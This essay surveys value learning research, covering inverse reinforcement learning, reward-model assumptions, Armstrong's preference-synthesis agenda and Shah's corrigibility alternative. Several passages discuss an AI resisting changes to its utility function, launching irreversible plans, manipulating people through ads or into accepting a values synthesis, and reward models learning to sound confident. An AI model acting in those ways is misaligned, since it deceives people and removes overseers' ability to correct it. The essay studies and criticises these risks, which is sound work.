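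Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the fruit table, but should still allow hybrids that use one of those pairs in some situations and a different pair in others.

Knowing how a person thinks might help reveal their preferences. In the paper's example, Alice has a full house at poker and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if we knew which parts of the program represented each. In his later research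 plan, Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah wanted to know how weak the assumptions could be while still allowing some form of IRL. Assuming a particular bias is risky, because the wrong one can be as misleading as assuming perfect rationality. In his example, a graduate student keeps missing deadlines. A system that attributes this to overvaluing short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

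Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough to infer the person's preferences, since a planner with its signs reversed can be equally consistent. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward function for some tasks.

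They tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Two demonstrators overvalued immediate rewards, and one of these foresaw its own temptation and took a detour to avoid it. Three others were, respectively, overconfident about where their moves would take them, underconfident about it, and unable to plan far ahead. A sixth was unbiased, and the researchers added a noisy version of each. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the reward function it had inferred and measuring what percentage of the available true reward the plan collected.

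| Method | Average of all 12 | Unbiased, no noise | Unbiased, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network that learns biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns biases | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network that learns biases without either extra assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
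| Exact planning algorithm | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Without either extra assumption, the method collected almost nothing, as we would expect from the theorem. With one of them, learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average. Knowing some of the true rewards helped less than Shah had expected.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the inaccuracy of the neural network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases, because an exact algorithm reached 98.1% with the unbiased demonstrator. Their results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact algorithm beat the learning methods with every noiseless demonstrator, including the biased ones, but it almost completely failed with some of the noisy ones, and its average was well below that of either learning method. An exact planner that allows for noise would be a fairer comparison. Shah later told the podcast AXRP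 that a method assuming noisy rationality would do better without the network. The experiment also involved no real people, who may have different biases in different tasks.

Shah was lukewarm about the results when he talked to Perry. He had shown neither that the approach would never work nor that it deserved more resources, and he put himself "maybe more on the negative side". By the AXRP interview in December 2020, he was not at all convinced the paper would matter for aligning very advanced AI, though he still thought better ways of learning what people want would be valuable.

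### Russell's reply

Perry put Armstrong's claim to Russell in the October 2019 Future of Life Institute interview. Russell agreed that people aren't perfectly rational but denied that it is fundamentally impossible to recover their preferences from behaviour. He said it was logically possible that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, wanted to lose every game but had such backwards decision-making that he kept playing the best moves he could find. Even his joy at winning might be a failed attempt to look unhappy. Russell traced this idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who discussed it under the name "radical interpretation".

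Russell objected that such explanations empty the word "preference" of meaning. If a chess player resigns whenever he could checkmate in one move, it would make no sense to say he really wants to win. Likewise, if someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be "daft" to say they prefer coal but are too stupid to choose it. Russell proposed assuming "minimal rationality", meaning that when a choice is obvious, people will generally make it. An observer can start from those cases and work back to the harder ones.

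Armstrong and Mindermann said this kind of assumption was necessary. They call it normative because it concerns what counts as a preference or a mistake and cannot be learned from observation. Russell bases his on the meaning of "preference", which is a good reason to accept it, but he still has to make the assumption before he can interpret the data. He said that he and Armstrong didn't "radically disagree" and that the difference might be one of emphasis. Shah had suggested much the same assumption ten months earlier, adding that people become less likely to choose well as a task demands more computation. He said that how to determine when a choice is obvious was another question.

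Minimal rationality rules out the anti-greedy planner, which gets every obvious choice wrong, but it doesn't settle how people make other choices. A planner could choose well in the obvious cases and in all others do whatever we saw the person do, regardless of reward. This planner satisfies Russell's assumption and fits all the evidence, but under it, difficult choices provide no evidence about the reward. To learn from those choices, the observer must also assume something about how people make them.

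That further assumption is easy to make in a game. Russell mentioned Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo because he couldn't calculate the winning moves. His goal was the same in hard positions as in easy ones, so an observer who knows that he wants to win can treat the losing moves as mistakes. The assumption is harder to make about the graduate student, who would accept a finished paper if it took no work. That choice doesn't show how many free evenings the student would give up for the paper, so an observer can't tell how much of the delay is bad planning and how much is a preference for doing other things.

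Addiction is harder still, because taking a drug that is within reach needs no difficult calculation. Under minimal rationality, taking the drug could therefore count as a preference, although Russell also listed weakness of will among the ways people depart from rationality. When Perry raised the example in Hadfield-Menell's second Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell said that calling addiction a change in values instead of a change in beliefs takes a philosophical stance. The person may now value the drug above everything else, or may have the same values as before and wrongly believe that the drug serves those values. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour. Perry objected that a friend would easily see the harm, since the person is losing control and shortening their life. Hadfield-Menell agreed, but replied that the friend's judgement relied on normative assumptions.

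The same ambiguity could give a system an incentive to manipulate people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. Even if it assigns this explanation a low probability, it may still gain from manipulation, because it can choose to instil a desire that is very easy to satisfy.

Russell wasn't worried by the theorem because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time. Shah thought we do this by using ourselves as a model of how the other person thinks, which works because people are so similar. He thought we do it less well across cultures, and had noticed that Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same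 behaviour. Anyone copying human assumptions into a machine would therefore have to choose whose assumptions to copy.

### How wrong the model can be

Any model of human behaviour will contain errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) wrote that this misspecification may be manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, and "practically insurmountable" if they cause large ones. For three standard models of behaviour, including perfect choice and noisy rationality, they worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when the model is right, and which departures from the model lead to faulty conclusions.

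The experiments that Skalse and Abate cite are partly encouraging. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduces them. Freedman and colleagues found that misjudging which options a person had is sometimes catastrophic.

A bias can even help an observer infer preferences, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn which one they prefer. The difficulty therefore lies in not knowing how a person is irrational.

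### What reward models assume about choice

Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they train a reward model on human comparisons, using pairs of answers instead of the video clips that Christiano and colleagues used. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β = 1. Adding the same number to every score is harmless because it changes none of the probabilities. A lack of comparisons matters more, because scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

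The model treats irrationality as random error. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that labellers may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. If they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 73% of the time, the model will score the confident answer about 1 point higher. The labellers may like confidence, or they may want the truth and mistake confidence for a sign of it. The comparisons fit both explanations, but a language model trained on the scores will learn to sound confident either way.

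*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions in the Bradley–Terry model and says that real data often violate them:

- Preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- A single number captures everything that matters about an answer.
- Only the difference between two scores affects the choice.
- Comparisons are independent of one another, with no effects from who the labeller is.

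*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences can be circular when different qualities dominate different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences.

When labellers disagree, the reward model acts as a voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the best-fitting model ranks answers by the Borda count, which gives an answer points for every alternative it beats. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points and B averages 1.4. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the reward model will score B highest, although most of them prefer A to both alternatives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language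 model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. Collecting more pairwise data won't necessarily reveal the disagreement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that finite pairwise data can't identify the different types of labeller, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation, since labels also reflect fatigue, the instructions and the labellers' expertise. This is sensible, but it doesn't show a developer which labels to discount. If labellers prefer a confident wrong answer, more comparisons from them would only reinforce the reward model's error. To correct it, the developer has to check the facts separately and assume that the labellers would rather have the truth.

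## Combining a person's preferences into a utility function

Armstrong concluded from the impossibility theorem that a machine needs a definition of preference based on something other than behaviour. His Research Agenda v0.9 (2019) gives such a definition and a procedure for turning a person's many conflicting preferences into a utility function, a single numerical ranking of whole outcomes. He told the Future of Life Institute that preferences are found in people's mental models of the world, where they label some states of affairs as better than others. People may lie about what they want or act against it, but he treats the option they are thinking of as better as their actual preference at that moment.

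This is Armstrong's normative assumption, and he admits that nothing compels anyone to adopt it. The assumption avoids the theorem because mental models are inside the brain, so two people who behave identically could have different ones. One difficulty, which he acknowledges, is that we would rather not have some of the judgements in our heads. Someone who is afraid of flying may wish they weren't, whereas someone on a rollercoaster wants to be a little afraid.

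### From partial preferences to a ranking

The procedure starts from partial preferences. In Armstrong's example, someone going to the cinema would prefer to take a friend. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, present or absent. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the preference. Each partial preference also has a weight for how strongly the person feels about it.

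Finding these preferences means working out what the patterns in a brain refer to. Armstrong thinks researchers can test this empirically. If they theorize that some pattern of firing represents hunger, but the pattern predicts that the person is about to have sex rather than eat, their theory is wrong. People have only a few preferences in mind at any moment, so the agenda also includes the judgements they would make if asked a short hypothetical question. It excludes long scenarios, because a questioner could use them to talk a person into a preference.

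The next step is to extend each preference beyond the situation it came from. A system would group the cinema preference with others about films and friends, then work out what they imply in less familiar cases, such as whether meeting a friend in very convincing virtual reality counts as being with them. Some concepts don't extend well. For example, a preference for "natural" products may make little sense in a world full of new technology, but people who use the word often mean healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas extend better.

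The system must then put the preferences on a common scale, since the units of each are arbitrary. Armstrong was using mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0:

normalised score = (score − average) / (best − average)

Suppose someone is choosing between a dull job near home (A), a moderately interesting job some distance away (B) and a fascinating job abroad (C). The jobs score 0, 3 and 9 on the person's preference for interesting work, and 6, 3 and 0 on their preference for time with family. The averages are 4 and 3, which are 5 and 3 below the highest scores, so the system divides the first set of scores by 5 and the second by 3. It then multiplies each normalised score by the preference's weight and adds the results for each job.

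| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting work, normalised | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | C |
| Time with family, normalised | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | A |
| Sum weighted 55/45 towards work | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.1 | C |
| Lower of the two scores | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1 | B |

Armstrong admitted that he had found no normalisation method with all the formal properties one would want. One weakness of mean-max is that the average depends on how we count the outcomes. If we list A twice, as two local jobs that differ only in the colour of the office, the scores become −0.5, 0 and 1 for work and 1, −0.33 and −1.67 for family. With the 55/45 weighting, A now scores highest instead of C, although nothing the person cares about has changed.

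### Do small changes in weight matter?

Armstrong accepted that small changes in weight could lead to very different outcomes, especially if a powerful AI was acting on them. His example was a mixture of total utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which maximises the average. An AI that weighted them 50/50 might create a very different world from one that weighted them 55/45, and few people who hold both views could say which mixture was theirs. He argued that the quality of the outcome, as judged by our current preferences, should still stay about the same.

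The job example partly supports him. Moving from equal weights to 55/45 changes the choice from A to C, but C is only 0.1 worse than A under the old weights, and A is only 0.09 worse than C under the new ones. These losses add up to 0.19, which is the change in weight (0.05) multiplied by the difference between A and C in the gap between the two preferences' scores (3.8). A small change in weight therefore causes only a small loss in overall score unless the preferences disagree enormously, which is possible because mean-max normalisation sets no lower limit on scores.

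The effect on a single preference can be much larger. When the choice moves from A to C, time with family drops from its best possible score to its worst. If that means never seeing one's children, most people would call the change qualitative.

Armstrong responds by including all of a person's preferences, so that some of them will count against any disaster. Suppose the person also prefers to avoid total separation from their family, and the jobs score 1, 1 and 0 on this preference, or 1, 1 and −2 after normalisation. Even if this preference has a weight of only 10 and the other two have a combined weight of 100, the system picks A at both 50/50 and 55/45, and doesn't switch to C until work outweighs family by about 61 to 39. Armstrong's claim about weights therefore depends on the system succeeding at the earlier, harder steps of finding the extra preference and understanding what it refers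 to.

He thinks preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile than preferences about the world, such as wanting GDP to rise, so he treats them more cautiously. By default he adds up preferences about the world, since few are exact opposites and some compromise is usually available. For preferences about identity, he suggests a smoothed version of taking the lowest score. If the two rows of the table scored how adventurous and how devoted to family a person might become, the option with the highest weighted sum would always sacrifice one trait and would never be B, whatever the weights. Comparing the options by their lower score would select B, because neither trait scores very badly there.

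### Meta-preferences

These rules are only defaults. People also have meta-preferences, such as wanting to be more generous or to put long-term goals ahead of cake, and these can change the weights of other preferences or how the system combines them. *Full toy model for preference learning* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a small demonstration in which a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot dislikes seeing objects move along the belt, but has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one elsewhere. The procedure fills this gap by giving eggs on the belt the same average value as eggs elsewhere. Oddly, this makes an egg on some parts of the belt worth more than an egg on the floor.

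A meta-preference then corrects this. The robot holds that only preferences involving the bins should matter, strongly enough to reduce the weight of the belt preferences to zero. It also wants to treat eggs and cubes alike, but this meta-preference is too weak to remove the difference completely. So a meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences, and a vague wish to live by some formal code needn't override a strong love for a particular person.

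Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), was sceptical about this step. People often propose principles for reasoning about their values that would be disastrous if a machine followed them, so more layers of meta-reasoning made him trust the result less. He also suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in extracting partial preferences, which requires a system to understand people's concepts at the right level. For example, wanting to be healthy might be compatible with becoming a cyborg, while wanting one's organs in a particular state would not be. A system trained purely to predict people may describe them at a lower level than they describe themselves, and so extend their values wrongly.

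Steiner compared the agenda to a blueprint for a dam by someone who hadn't yet studied water or steel. He also thought too many of its parts were designed by hand. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power had beaten systems built from human-designed features, a pattern that the computer scientist Rich Sutton called "the bitter lesson". When Perry raised Sutton's essay, Armstrong replied that researchers in those fields could check whether a program had won the game or recognised the picture. A synthesis of someone's values can't be checked against a known answer in this way, so more data can't show that it has oversimplified them. His hand-written rules were mainly meant to prevent such disasters. This is a good reason to have some rules, but it doesn't show that his are the right ones. He agreed that the procedure needed experimental testing.

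### Values that don't reach far enough

Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought only the last was really hard to deal with. Contradictions usually allow a compromise. In the agenda's example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. To handle change, the procedure uses a person's preferences at one time. Armstrong thought it could limit manipulation by removing the AI's incentive to influence what it learns. Underdefined values are harder because a person may have no preference about a situation they have never considered.

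He asked Perry to imagine a race of people bred to be slaves, who don't enjoy slavery but want very strongly to be slaves. Our objections to slavery developed in a world where it is nearly always involuntary and backed by force, and where people mostly enjoy getting what they want. These people would want their slavery but not enjoy it, so our intuitions conflict. A milder case is an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. Citizens may have firm views about tyranny and about respecting elections but no view about the combination, and the view they form may depend on which facts they hear first.

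A powerful AI could create many such situations by reshaping minds, bodies and societies. Armstrong wanted to avoid futures in which our moral categories break down, because he thought they were more likely to bring a large loss than a large gain. He did not object to advanced technology itself, and thought the world of *Star Trek* would be fine because we already understand its moral choices.

The agenda suggested that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. One reader objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong replied that the problem was to work out what people's concepts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. This is a large concession because the later steps need preferences that already cover the outcomes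 they compare.

Armstrong and the reader also discussed how far the AI's own intelligence could help. Armstrong had argued that even a rough approximation of the synthesis would avoid the worst outcomes. An AI might consider ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain, but if we can see that most people's preferences oppose this, a very intelligent AI can see it too. The reader pointed out that if a separate algorithm produces the utility function and hands it to the AI, the AI's intelligence is no evidence that the algorithm works. Armstrong replied that he was assuming the ideal synthesis was already a good definition of what people want, in which case a clever AI could approximate it well. He left the question of whether the definition was good to the rest of the agenda and said it needed more research.

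### Why a fixed utility function

Perry asked why Armstrong wanted to build a utility function when people don't have one. Armstrong answered that other kinds of preference tend to drift, and that it would be better to choose a good utility function now than to drift into an arbitrary one. For example, someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then be tempted to go back to the mousse. Most people notice the cycle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expected that as people gained more control over their own minds, the wish to avoid such pointless losses would make them more consistent anyway. He thought some investment bankers had already turned themselves into near-maximisers of expected money.

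Perry suggested that someone might want their preferences to depend on the order of events. Armstrong said a utility function could include that, as it can include almost anything. For example, it can represent a rule-based morality by assigning 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. This flexibility answers the complaint that utility functions are too simple, but it weakens the argument from stability. If a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preference, most of the protection against drift must come from fixing its content, which is the step people have most reason to fear getting wrong.

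He did not want to determine the content by having people reflect until their preferences and meta-preferences agreed, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Very simple preferences reach it easily, so he feared the search for it would throw away most of what people value. If many different minds ended up with the same preferences, he would take that as a sign that the process had discarded the details.

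In a post called *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, Armstrong told a cautionary tale about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want after idealised reflection. The tale follows successive versions of himself. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 cares about all humans equally and wants to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 begins to wonder why humans should count for more than animals. As he told it to Perry, later Armstrongs value insects and then rocks as much as people, and finally get rid of people because of the damage they can do to mountains. Each Armstrong approves of the next, but the first would be horrified by the last. Armstrong's remedy is to check each step against what compassion meant to the original person.

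A drawback of staying close to the starting point is that the procedure doesn't correct bad values, so an evil person's utility function will be evil. It does correct factual mistakes, so if someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly think it will make them happy, the system will favour their happiness over the date.

Armstrong gave the plan a 10% chance of working and thought it 95% likely that some of its ideas would help other approaches. Two gaps in it worried him most. He expected people to reject almost any account of their values just because a machine had produced it, and he saw no way to include this reaction in the synthesis. People also want to keep learning and improving morally. A fixed utility function allows some of this, since people can still learn facts and skills, but Armstrong said this didn't cover everything he meant by moral learning. He couldn't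 say how to allow the rest without letting values drift at random.

The agenda suggests an uncomfortable answer to the first problem, which is that if we were confident the synthesis was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would rebel more and trust the AI less, and suggested letting them change the result instead. That seems right to me only in that manipulation is worse, because allowing the AI to manipulate people into agreeing with it removes one of the few ways to find out that it is wrong.

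### Shah's case for asking again

Nine months earlier, Shah had given the Future of Life Institute an argument against inferring a utility function and optimising it over the long term. He started from the same observation as Armstrong, that values don't extend reliably to new circumstances. For example, most people favour giving everyone an equal vote, but if people could copy themselves as software, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. Shah doubted that we would still want equal votes then, though nobody has had to think it through. He compared this to distributional shift, the tendency of machine learning systems to fail on data unlike their training data, because life so far has trained our values and the future will be different.

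Perry asked whether a system could simply keep updating its estimate. Shah said that a system optimising its current utility function has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that function. It might also begin long-term plans that look good now but that people can't reverse once their views have changed. He thought a system uncertain about the utility function, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, might avoid some of these problems, but he wasn't sure.

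Shah preferred to build systems that do what people want now and adapt as those wants change. Such a corrigible system would try to help, keep people in control of any power it had, and ask when their wishes might have changed. It could also learn norms that most people share, such as those against stealing or smashing glasses in restaurants, which are easier to infer than a complete set of values. Shah was then publishing the Value Learning sequence, a collection of posts by himself and others, whose first part argues against defining a utility function and optimising it. He admitted that his alternative had few concrete details.

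Armstrong thought approaches like this would still need part of his project. A system meant to have little impact on the world must count a nuclear war as a big change, but not switching on an orange light, and that distinction can't be drawn from physics alone. But he added that Hitler, Gandhi and Thanos, the comic-book villain, would all agree about such cases. If so, a cautious system needs only the human values that nearly everyone shares, which favours Shah's approach at least for the near future.

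Shah's approach still faces the problem of moral learning. He wanted his values to change as he learned more, but not in ways he wouldn't endorse. He gave social media as an example of a new influence on people. A system that waits for people to adapt and then does what they want needs some way to distinguish changes they would endorse from changes they wouldn't, and Armstrong had no general account of how to do that either.

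### Combining different people's preferences

Neither Armstrong nor Hadfield-Menell had a worked-out method for combining the preferences of many people. In *Combining individual preference utility functions* (2019), Armstrong starts from the obvious method of weighting each person's utility function by its intensity and adding them up. One difficulty is that many preferences are about how other people live, such as a wish to spread one's religion. He told Perry that altruistic people shouldn't lose out because some of their preferences are for other people's benefit, so he would count those separately and give their personal preferences some extra weight. Preferences for harming others are harder to handle. Armstrong thought that enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess was fine and that wanting to lower someone into boiling acid wasn't, but he couldn't say exactly where the line falls.

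Hadfield-Menell was wary of choosing any formula for combining people's values. He told the Future of Life Institute in April 2018 that whoever picks the method indirectly imposes their own morals on everyone else. If he had to specify one, he would devote equal optimisation effort to each individual and let the resulting "parliament" decide how to combine values. AI systems might argue on people's behalf, as in a court.

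His proposal leaves more for the people affected to decide, but giving each individual equal effort is itself a rule for aggregating preferences. Shah's example shows how it could fail, because someone with a million copies would get a million shares of that effort. Armstrong's sum has the same weakness unless it limits how much copies count, and he listed who gets to count as one of the big open problems. Developers who train reward models on many people's comparisons already use an aggregation rule, the Borda count, whether or not they chose it.

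### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

By September 2022, Armstrong had left the Future of Humanity Institute for a company called Aligned AI and was working mainly on underdefined values. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described how a goal can break down when the concepts behind it do. Suppose an AI earns rewards for pictures of smiling people, all of which have the word "happy" written on them. Once it learns to change the text, it can put "happy" on a sad face, and its training doesn't show whether the face or the word was the goal. Armstrong's team wanted the AI to notice that the face and the word no longer matched and to generate several candidate goals. He thought the main difficulty was including the right one, and that asking a person to choose among them was only a stopgap for current systems.

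When no candidate is clearly right, a system could act conservatively across all of them. Armstrong suggested, for example, adding the logarithms of their scores, which heavily penalises any outcome that even one candidate rates close to zero. This resembles his earlier treatment of identity preferences. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that conservative combination fails when two candidates are exact opposites. A preference for a healthy bank balance might reverse when some irrelevant counter reaches a certain number, and no compromise satisfies both versions. Armstrong agreed that the approach was more a placeholder than a full method. He would dismiss the reversal because nothing in people's preferences or meta-preferences supports it, and he cited his 2019 agenda as the way to include that evidence.

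The new work therefore kept much of the old plan but began with small experiments on image classifiers instead of a complete design. It also gave him a different view of corrigibility, which he described as extrapolating the familiar concept of a well-intentioned assistant to superhuman abilities. On that view, Shah's alternative depends on solving a version of the same problem.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a more basic criticism of plans like the 2019 agenda, arguing that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. If interesting work and time with family are incommensurable, there are no correct weights for the normalised scores in the job example. Armstrong had already conceded something close to this on AXRP, saying that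 for most people the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined. He thought this was acceptable because most of the answers people might give still lead to a world that contains both art and people.
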